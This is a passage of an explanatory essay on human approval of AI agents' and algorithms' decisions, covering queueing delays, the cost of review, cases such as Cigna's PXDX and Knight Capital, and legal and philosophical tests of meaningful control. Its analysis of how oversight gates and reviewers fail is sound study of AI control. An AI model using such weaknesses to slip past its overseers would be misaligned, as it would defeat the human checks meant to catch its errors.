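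These ideas draw on earlier research, but Mitchell and colleagues didn't test them on people supervising agents. They note that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

Some critics expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people's skills will decline. The three-year colonoscopy study is some evidence that the critics are right, at least about people who keep doing the task themselves.

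Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with others who think that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that an explanation can increase misplaced trust and that no screen can fix the fatigue of a long shift. The experiments on explanations described earlier support their point about trust.

Oversight may also matter less as training makes AI systems more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues answer that much of this training relies on human ratings, which get worse if the raters do. Their argument is weaker for refunds, because the retailer can train the agent on the price in the order database rather than on human approvals. But even a much better agent would make some errors. If it got one refund in 1,000 wrong, the reviewer would see about one real error a day and have little chance to learn what errors look like. Bainbridge also expected this problem, and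 concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

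## What approval costs in time and money

Some customers would have to wait even if the reviewer never left the desk. Breaks, training and practice without the AI take the reviewer away from the queue, so customers wait longer.

### How long a refund waits

The refund agent proposes 100 refunds an hour, and the reviewer can check 120 at 30 seconds each. Some customers still have to wait because refunds arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. If ten arrive at once, the last customer waits five minutes. The reviewer can't work ahead in quiet periods because there is nothing to check yet.

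A standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay:

**mean time in system = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)**

Here λ is the number of refunds that arrive per hour, and μ is the number the reviewer can check per hour. The time in the system runs from the agent's proposal to the reviewer's answer.

| Refunds arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time in system |
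|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 100 | 83% | 3 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 12 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | 1 hour |
| 120 or more | 100% | The queue never clears |

Going from 100 refunds an hour to 115 quadruples the delay, even though the reviewer still has a little time to spare. At 100 an hour, the reviewer's ten idle minutes in every hour keep the average wait down to three minutes, though a manager who sees that idle time may think the company is wasting money.

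The formula assumes one reviewer, refunds that arrive at random, and review times that vary widely. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the mean delay would be 1.75 minutes at 100 refunds an hour and 6.25 minutes at 115. Consistent review times therefore cut the delay by half at most, and the reviewer still can't keep up with more than 120 refunds an hour.

Even short breaks use up the reviewer's spare capacity. A ten-minute break every hour cuts capacity from 120 refunds an hour to 100, which is the number that arrive. After an hour's lunch, 100 refunds are waiting. Without further breaks, the reviewer handles only 20 more refunds an hour than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes five hours.

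At 115 refunds an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the mean wait from 12 minutes to about 40 seconds, but each reviewer would be idle more than half the time. Escalation is cheaper. If the software flags only 10 refunds an hour for review, the mean wait for those is 33 seconds, and the other customers don't wait.

A three-minute wait for approval hardly matters to a customer whose bank takes days to show a refund, but it matters much more to an agent that needs approval at every step. With 50 approvals in a row at three minutes each, the agent spends two and a half hours waiting, and if nobody is there to answer, it stops. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and finished three sets of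 code changes, whereas if every command had needed approval, it would have waited all night for the first one.

### A faster AI with the same reviewer

Suppose the refund agent takes 10 seconds to work out a refund, and the customer then waits three minutes for the reviewer. Making the agent ten times as fast would cut the total wait only from 3 minutes 10 seconds to 3 minutes 1 second. It wouldn't increase the number of refunds paid either, because the reviewer would still approve only 120 an hour, even if the agent proposed 1,000.

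The same limit applies to longer tasks. If a developer takes two hours to write a change to a program and a colleague takes one hour to review it, an AI that writes ten times as fast reduces the total from three hours to 1 hour 12 minutes. Making the AI even faster can save at most another 12 minutes. The colleague can also review only eight changes in an eight-hour day, however many the AI writes.

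There are signs of this in the software industry. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 700 software firms, in which coding agents significantly increased how much code developers produced but not how much software the firms shipped. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls reviewing the next bottleneck. Review probably explains some of the gap. Testing software and deciding what to build may explain some of it too, and agents may write more lines for the same feature.

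Human developers at Google still review the code that AI writes, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In October 2024, AI wrote only 25 percent of the company's new code. Review hasn't prevented all gains in speed, since the company says that agents and developers together completed one complex code migration six times as fast as they could have a year earlier.

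Auto mode removes some of the approvals. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use it ship about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes. Anthropic doesn't say how it made the comparison, and people who turn on auto mode may already have been the heavier users. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the changes. Vorwerck adds that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. If both figures are right, waiting for permission was probably not the main limit on how much developers shipped.

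Those extra pull requests usually need a human reviewer too. If a team's reviewers can handle 120 a week and its developers submit 100, a 25 percent increase means 125 submissions, and the backlog grows by five every week. Removing approval for individual commands can therefore shift the delay to approving finished work. That may still be an improvement, since a finished change is easier to judge than fifty separate commands.

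### More cases than anyone can read

When more cases arrive than reviewers can check, an organization can hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases, or let the backlog grow. It can also have them spend less time on each case. With a fixed number of cases and reviewers, the time available is

**seconds per decision = reviewers × hours × 3,600 ÷ decisions**

A reviewer who checks 1,000 refunds in a ten-hour day has 36 seconds for each. At 5,000 refunds a day, that falls to about 7 seconds, and at 30,000 it falls to 1.2 seconds.

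In many US states, company doctors must review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records of PXDX, a system at the US insurer Cigna. The software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for the test or procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took about ten seconds.

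At that speed, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. A later ProPublica article reports that Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorization, a doctor's decision before treatment on whether the insurer will pay. A former reviewer recalled colleagues saying that even four minutes was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full-time for the two months. Alan Muney, who led the team that created PXDX, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors.

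Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was created to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews come after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. But a patient may still have to pay the bill. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, and an independent reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal.

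In April 2024, the Israeli publication +972 Magazine reported that Israel's army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers said they spent 20 seconds approving each strike, although they knew that Lavender was wrong about roughly 10 percent of people. Many checked only that the target was a man, which could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man wrongly marked as a militant.

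*Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) puts the reported length of the list at up to 37,000 people. One officer would need about 206 hours to review that many at 20 seconds each, or 37,000 hours at an hour each. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an Israeli intelligence officer who had told another outlet a year earlier that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

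The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF, deny using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. They describe the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. They say their directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and their procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm. They don't address the 20-second figure in their statement. That figure came from unnamed officers, and Meyer notes that Fortune, which published his article, couldn't verify their accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defense institute, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems, but finds that the evidence points to a greater concern with speed than with accuracy.

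A short review can be effective. People in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds per request and still blocked most of the overreach, because each request was a plain sentence and they needed no other information. Reviewing a medical claim or a military target requires opening and reading the file, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

Software can produce cases faster than people can check them, but managers or commanders decide how many to act on, so they share responsibility for the speed. If the accounts are accurate, both organizations could have acted on fewer cases.

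### Too fast to approve

Some systems act so quickly that no number of reviewers could approve each action. On August 1, 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's software for sending stock orders to the market cost the US brokerage more than $460 million. The software was not AI in today's sense, but an AI agent with the same access could fail just as fast.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who missed one of eight servers when installing an update. That server still had a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

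That is almost 1,500 trades a second, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute. A person who took 30 seconds to approve each trade would have needed more than 33,000 hours.

Knight's main risk monitor relied entirely on the people watching it, since it raised no alerts and didn't display position limits. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened but couldn't quickly work out where it came from. In one attempt at a fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old program on those servers too.

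People had a much better chance to prevent the loss before trading began. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Checking the installation would have taken one approval, with no others waiting behind it, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the whole event.

Knight also had no automatic control to block new orders when the account holding the unwanted trades went over its $2 million limit.

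The retailer could use both kinds of protection, with a person approving each new version of the agent and the payment system limiting total refunds per hour. If the average refund is $40, the agent normally pays out about $4,000 an hour. Suppose a fault made it send ten refunds a second. A cap of $6,000 an hour would stop it within 15 seconds. If a person had to stop it instead and took ten minutes to notice, the agent would have paid out $240,000.

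### When a review is worth its price

If there is time for a review, the company still has to decide whether to pay for one. Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong, d the detection rate, and L the average loss from an error that nobody stops. Reviewing a decision then prevents a loss of p × d × L on average, and it pays when

**p × d × L > reviewer time + delay + false rejections**

with each cost on the right counted per decision.

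Suppose the refund reviewer costs $40 an hour, so a 30-second review costs 33 cents. With p at 0.01 and d at 0.6, a review prevents a loss of 0.6 percent of L on average. If we ignore delay and false rejections, the review pays for itself only when a wrong refund costs more than about $56.

The calculations so far assume that a wrong refund costs the retailer $40. At that figure, checking every refund loses money, because it prevents $240 of losses a day but costs $333 in wages. Checking would break even if a wrong refund cost $56. Including ten false rejections a day at $10 each raises the break-even figure to $72, and it rises to $77 if each minute of waiting also costs a cent in lost goodwill.

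The detection rate, d, matters as much as the wage. A better screen that raised d to 0.8 without slowing the reviewer would cut the $56 to $42. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's average tester would raise the $56 to $245.

Checking a random tenth of the refunds before payment doesn't change the break-even point, because it has a tenth of the cost and a tenth of the benefit. Choosing which refunds to check does change it. The next table uses the risk scores from the escalation example:

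| Refunds checked per day | Wages | Errors caught | Wages per error caught | Wages per extra error, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 riskiest | $7 | 2.4 | $3 | |
| 100 riskiest | $33 | 4.8 | $7 | $11 |
| 300 riskiest | $100 | 5.4 | $19 | $111 |
| All 1,000 | $333 | 6 | $56 | $389 |

The last column is the one to use when deciding how many refunds to check. Checking 300 refunds costs an average of $19 per error caught, but the first 100 checks catch 4.8 of those 5.4 errors. The other 200 cost $67 and catch 0.6 of an error. If each error loses $40, the retailer should check the 100 riskiest refunds and pay the rest without checking them. If each error lost $400, even the last 700 checks would roughly break even, before counting delay and false rejections.

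Sampling after payment needs a different calculation because it is valuable for detecting when the agent gets worse. A daily sample of 100 costs $33, or about $12,000 a year. If an update raises the error rate from 1 to 5 percent, the agent makes 40 extra errors a day, which cost $1,600. With the alarm rule described earlier, the company would detect the change in less than two days on average, after about $2,800 of extra losses. If it found out from its accounts a month later, it would have lost $48,000. The sample is therefore worth the money if a similar rise in errors happens at least once in about four years, though the company would also have to investigate around eight false alarms a year.

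An automated reviewer costs little to run compared with a human one. Anthropic describes the extra computing for auto mode as small and no longer charges users on its individual and Team plans for it. The reviewer's drawbacks are mostly the errors it misses and the sound actions it blocks.

Insurers also compare the cost of a review with its benefit. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim in the usual way, with a review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. Muney said it was cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims than to review them. PXDX removed most of the review cost. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. If a full review cost a few hundred dollars, Cigna would have spent more on each denial than it saved.

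The loss in Cigna's calculation was a payment it might not owe. Cigna did not bear a patient's loss from a wrongful denial unless the patient appealed. The break-even rule gives a different answer depending on whose losses L includes, and a company has little reason to include losses other than its own.

The rule is also hard to use for rare disasters. Suppose an agent could destroy records worth $10 million to the company. At 33 cents a check and a detection rate of 0.6, review pays if the agent would do this more than once in 18 million actions. No company can measure a rate that low by sampling, so it has to guess. It makes sense to assume a high rate, because a check costs far less than losing the records, but it is better to remove the agent's permission to delete them.

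### Check everything or check nothing

Factories faced this problem long before AI. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from *Out of the Crisis*, by the American statistician W. Edwards Deming. Suppose inspecting one part costs k1 and repairing a finished product that contains a bad part costs k2. The cheapest policy is to inspect nothing if the share of bad parts is below k1 ÷ k2, and to inspect everything if it is above.

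To see why, let k be the cost of finding a replacement part. With full inspection, the average cost per part is k1 + p × k, because the factory inspects every part and replaces the bad ones. With no inspection, it is p × (k2 + k), because each bad part leads to a repair and a replacement. The replacement cost, p × k, is the same in both cases, so full inspection is cheaper when k1 is less than p × k2.

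One of Deming's examples is a television maker that paid 30 cents to test each circuit. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing made sense only if more than 1 circuit in 100 was bad. The actual rate was 1.5 in 10,000. The company tested every circuit anyway, which wasted almost 30 cents on each and, with 60 circuits in a set, nearly $18 per television. In another example, a department store paid 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate of 1 in 2,000, so the store should have checked them all.

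Deming's rule is the break-even rule for a perfect inspector, with d equal to 1 and no false rejections or delays. Review then saves money when p × L is greater than the cost of the check. A perfect refund reviewer would be worth hiring, because the agent's error rate of 1 percent is above the break-even rate of 0.83 percent (33 cents ÷ $40). With d at 0.6, the break-even rate rises to 1.39 percent, and the cheapest policy is to check no refunds instead of all of them.

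The rule is to check every part or none because it assumes that all parts are equally likely to be bad. If checking one part saves money on average, so does checking the next. Risk scores let the retailer tell which refunds are riskier, so it can gain by checking only 100 out of 1,000. Among refunds that look equally risky, the choice is still all or none.

Fatigue raises the loss per error at which review breaks even. Among Anthropic's testers, the detection rate fell from 17 to 5 percent after 50 cases. If a refund reviewer's rate fell the same way, review would break even at a loss of $196 per error for the first 50 refunds and $667 after that. If errors cost $400 each, the retailer should have the reviewer check 50 refunds and then switch to other work.

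The rule also requires a known and stable error rate. Even when no inspection is the cheapest policy, a factory still has to inspect enough parts to know that its supplier's quality hasn't changed. Deming also assumed that the factory tests every finished product and so finds every bad part before shipping. The refund agent's decisions get no such final test, so if the retailer stops checking them, most wrong refunds will go unnoticed.

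### The pressure to remove the reviewer

Some people worry that competition will force companies to drop human review even where it is useful. Suppose two retailers use the same agent, but only one has people check every refund. The other saves $333 a day in wages and avoids $100 of false rejections, but loses an extra $240 to wrong refunds. It is therefore $193 a day better off, pays refunds immediately, and can cut its prices. The first retailer then has to drop its review or lose business.

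This does little harm for refunds, because checking all of them wasn't worth the cost. Competition is more dangerous when the benefit of a review goes to someone other than the company paying for it. Suppose each error cost the retailer $40 and its customers another $400, perhaps because the agent closed their accounts by mistake. Checking everything would prevent $2,640 of harm a day for $333 in wages, but the retailer would still lose money.

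Rare losses cause a similar problem. Full checking costs about $120,000 a year. If an unreviewed agent had a 5 percent chance each year of making a $10 million mistake, a reviewer who caught 60 percent of such mistakes would prevent an average of $300,000 in losses a year. Yet a competitor without a reviewer would have a 60 percent chance of going ten years without such a mistake. During those years its costs would be lower, and its managers would seem to have made the better decision.

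Evidence from insurance partly supports the argument. Muney said his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare before he moved to Cigna, and insurance executives told ProPublica that such systems existed in various forms throughout the industry. UnitedHealthcare said its technology complies with the law but did not directly say whether it had such a system. Competition could explain why the systems spread, but executives could also have brought a profitable idea with them when they changed jobs.

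The usual reply is that errors, lawsuits and lost customers also cost money, so a company that saves money by being careless will eventually lose money as a result. Knight, the best example, lost $460 million in less than an hour, and within a year its parent company had combined with another firm. The SEC (2013) also fined it $12 million, but the trading loss alone would have been reason enough to pay for a second technician.

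Cigna is a weaker example. The Hospitalist describes a lawsuit in which members of Cigna's health plans accused the company of breaking California's rules on reviewing claims, and Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that the system as described raised "some red flags". But Muney was certain that PXDX had saved billions of dollars. Liability and lost trust will restrain a company only if the people it harms notice and can do something about it. Knight's mistake harmed Knight itself, immediately and publicly, whereas a wrongful denial costs a patient a few hundred dollars, and most patients don't appeal.

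Some companies that speed up their agents still keep some checks. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who verifies each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they may be more careful than most. But their choices follow the break-even rule, since they spend staff time on checks where a mistake would be expensive or impossible to undo.

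A law requiring human review could remove the advantage of skipping it, because every competitor would have to pay for a reviewer. But companies could still save money by giving reviewers less time. Many states already required a doctor to review medical denials when Cigna was signing them in batches.

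## When human approval counts as control

If the reports about Cigna are right, a doctor there could sign 50 denials in about ten seconds, and each one would count as a doctor's decision. Few people would say the doctor controlled those decisions. Philosophers and lawmakers have proposed several tests for when a signature amounts to control.

### Four conditions for the reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only if they have:

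- *causal power*: they can change what the system does, or what happens as a result
- *epistemic access*: they know enough to recognize the risk and what would reduce it
- *self-control*: they can choose any of the actions open to them and carry it out
- *fitting intentions*: they want to do the job properly.

The refund reviewer has causal power over proposed payments, because no money moves until they approve. They would lose it if the software ignored their refusals, or if the agent could resubmit a refund until someone approved it. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that only seems to matter a "pseudo-option", and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. Even a reviewer who is a good check on overpayments has no power over wrongful denials, because the customers the agent turns down never reach the queue.

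Epistemic access depends largely on what the screen shows. A reviewer who sees the $25 price beside the $40 refund has the access needed to catch that error. Reviewers don't need perfect knowledge, but they need to know what their buttons do, including how rejecting a payment differs from responding to it.

A reviewer's self-control depends on the job as well as on character. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving cars, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Checking a queue of 1,000 refunds with 10 errors is similar, so the reviewer may have enough self-control in the morning and too little by the afternoon.

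A company can easily damage a reviewer's intentions by accident. A bonus for clearing the queue, for example, gives reviewers a reason to approve decisions without checking them. Sterz and colleagues also warn about people with conflicting roles, such as a hiring manager who has to prevent unfairness while inviting only the best candidates. Even accountability can backfire if reviewers have to file a report each time they overrule the AI, since some may approve a decision they doubt because they can't easily explain what's wrong with it.

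Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also roughly what philosophers require for moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues conclude that an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A company that gives a reviewer 1.2 seconds per case can't fairly hold them responsible for what they missed, because they had no chance to learn what was in the file.

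The four conditions are more useful for finding faults in a review than for proving that it works. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because this depends on the setting. The refund reviewer could meet all four conditions reasonably well and still miss 4 errors a day.

### Control without a reviewer

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it became popular before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They agree that being in the loop isn't enough, because a person in the loop might do nothing but push a button whenever a light goes on. Their two conditions for meaningful human control, *tracking* and *tracing*, don't require anyone to approve individual decisions.

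Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and human reasons, and would behave differently if they were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf photos. Its answers were usually right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

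A refund agent that uses list prices has the same flaw. It gets every full-price order right, so most of its refunds look fine, but the price the customer paid has no effect on the result. The retailer can test for this by rerunning an old case with only the price paid changed. If the agent still proposes $40, it isn't tracking the fact that matters. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, "the system" includes its human operators, so a reviewer who always corrected the amount would restore tracking, while one who caught 60 percent of these errors would restore it only partly.

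Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understood, or could have understood, what it could do, and knew that others could rightly hold them to account for it. That person doesn't have to be the one operating it. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when they crash, but we trace responsibility back to their decision to drink. If the refund reviewer approves a bad payment after seven hours without a break, responsibility may trace back to the manager who planned the shift.

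Operators have some responsibility too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. The refund reviewer, for example, should ask on the first day where the screen shows the price paid.

The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same company. Suppose the retailer removes the reviewer and programs the payment system never to refund more than the customer paid. Nobody then oversees individual refunds, so Sterz and colleagues' conditions have no one to apply to. But the limit depends on the right fact, which is how much the customer paid, and the manager who set it understood what it would do. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test, the company may have more control over refund amounts than it had with a tired reviewer.

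The two accounts also treat bad motives differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can pursue bad goals while under meaningful human control. On their account, a retailer that told its agent to underpay customers could be in full control of it. But a reviewer who went along with this would not have the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require. Sterz and colleagues' conditions are therefore more useful for designing a reviewer's job, while tracing is more useful for deciding who should answer for a job that nobody could have done well.

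### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. A refund agent isn't on the high-risk list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a decision, and stop the system safely.

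Among high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a person to approve each decision only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. According to a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of them can be the person operating the system. The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match can do great harm in those fields.

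Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in Article 14. The powers to override and stop the system are forms of causal power, and understanding the system's limits is part of epistemic access. But the article barely addresses the overseer's intentions, and its list covers the system's output but not its input. That omission would matter in the kettle example, where the output, $40, is easy to interpret but the reviewer would also need to see the $25 that should have gone in.

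Asking people to stay aware of automation bias is also a weak protection. In the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals who were warned about a biased AI still followed it as often as a fair one.

None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an annotated copy of *Article 14* now gives two later dates. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which were supposed to show companies how to comply.

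The same law weakened a general duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. Sterz and colleagues point out that a separate article requires companies using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### Data protection and weapons rules

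Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that such a rule, read literally, lets a company avoid it by adding any human involvement, however superficial. European regulators have tried to prevent this by saying in guidance that token involvement doesn't count.

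The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for someone who was then refused a loan. It argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

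By this reasoning, a person's final signature doesn't make a decision human if an earlier automated step has effectively settled it. The court didn't say how often a person has to disagree with the machine, and requiring a fixed percentage would be a mistake, since even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of the refund agent's proposals. A more useful test is whether the reviewer would have decided differently if the evidence had been different.

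The 2026 amendment to the AI Act didn't change the GDPR. The European Commission separately proposed in November 2025 to let companies automate decisions needed for a contract even where a person could make them.

The UK has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection rules took effect in February 2026. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Companies can now make many significant decisions this way, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it, and get a human to intervene.

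This gives a British company less reason to employ someone just to click "approve", because it can openly automate the decision and offer an appeal instead. Customers may be no worse off if that person would have approved decisions without checking them, but if the company would otherwise have paid for a careful review, they lose that check.

The US military's rule is looser still about individual decisions, since it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do this when deciding where and when to use a weapon, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Much of the human control therefore comes earlier, when a review can take longer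 than the 20 seconds reported from Gaza but can't account for who will be near the target during an attack.

### When an oversight rule protects a bad system

Green thinks rules like these can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasized that people must keep their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. None of those 7 defined "meaningful" precisely.

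His first criticism is that people can't do what the policies expect of them. His evidence is similar to the studies of judges and automation bias described earlier, and he notes that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. He concludes, more originally, that requiring ineffective oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system, because officials who would never let an unreliable algorithm decide alone may accept it once a person has to sign off.

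Green's best example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in such scores but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that isn't supposed to change any.

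He proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency should have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and provide experimental evidence that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar with surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the City Council agrees.

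Under Green's proposal, an algorithm's role depends on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision needs human discretion. A trustworthy algorithm can make most decisions that follow clear rules, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need discretion. In the remaining cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them. For the retailer, working out what a customer paid follows clear rules, but it takes discretion to decide whether to make an exception for a customer who missed the deadline because they were in hospital.

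A city council can also rubber-stamp a report, a weakness in the proposal that Green doesn't fully answer. Still, a council that considers one system over several weeks has a better chance of reviewing it well than an official who considers hundreds of cases a day has of reviewing each case well. Green's evidence about reviewers is also stronger for predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, than for decisions that a reviewer can check against a record.

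Even perfect reviewers wouldn't satisfy him entirely. If a city shouldn't be tracking people's faces at all, an official who corrects every false match makes the program harder to oppose. This is a good reason to decide whether to use a system before asking who will review its decisions, but it isn't an argument against review when the public does want the system.

### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of its cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the blame fell on them, although automation had left them with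 little practice at this kind of flying.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators did a poor job and could have checked the match, but they hadn't chosen to use the system.

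In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible people in this position feel. They asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen listed six, but for some participants an AI had blocked all but four, two or one of them as unsafe. Participants could also reject every action, though this couldn't save the drone. In the last emergency every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

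People with only one available action felt less responsible than people who had a choice. They also made better and faster decisions, because the AI left them only the right action in the earlier emergencies. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible they felt or how accurate they were. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as they leave a meaningful choice. However, the AI in this experiment made people more accurate only when it left them no choice.

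An approval gate resembles the one-action version, since the AI proposes one action and the person can accept or reject it. But if the refund reviewer rejects a proposal, the money stays where it is and someone can work out the right amount. Rejecting every action didn't save the drone, and participants did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. A company should therefore check what happens when its reviewer rejects a proposal. If rejecting always leads to a worse result than approving, it is close to a pseudo-option.

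The last emergency also shows that people can feel responsible without having control. Participants who had several actions to choose from felt more responsible than those who had one, although none of the actions could have prevented that crash. A designer could exploit this by adding useless buttons. The participants weren't professionals and no real drone was at risk, so the experiment can't show how strongly a trained reviewer would feel this, but it suggests that a company shouldn't treat a reviewer's sense of responsibility as evidence that the review works.

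### What approval can still do

People who defend human approval can accept much of this criticism. Their strongest argument is that a human reviewer can consider things the system leaves out. Sterz and colleagues list the hopes that people will be better than an AI at applying ethical and social norms and at judging unusual cases. The case of the customer who was in hospital is one example. Green agrees that decisions like this need human discretion, but he doubts that people exercise it well when they can see an algorithm's answer. The child-welfare workers described earlier are a partial counterexample, since they often noticed when a faulty score was too low.

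Approval also attaches a name to each decision. If a customer asks why the company refused a refund, someone should be able to answer, and a named reviewer makes it harder for anyone involved to blame the computer. But putting a name on the record doesn't give the reviewer more time or information. If the company uses the record only to find someone to punish, the reviewer becomes a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system they had little control over. The record is more useful if it also shows who set the reviewer's workload and who chose the agent.

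People affected by a decision may also want to appeal to a person. This is a good argument for offering appeals, but a weaker one for requiring approval in advance, because the refund reviewer normally decides without speaking to the customer. An appeal brings new information, such as a receipt, and it reaches a person only when someone thinks the decision is wrong.

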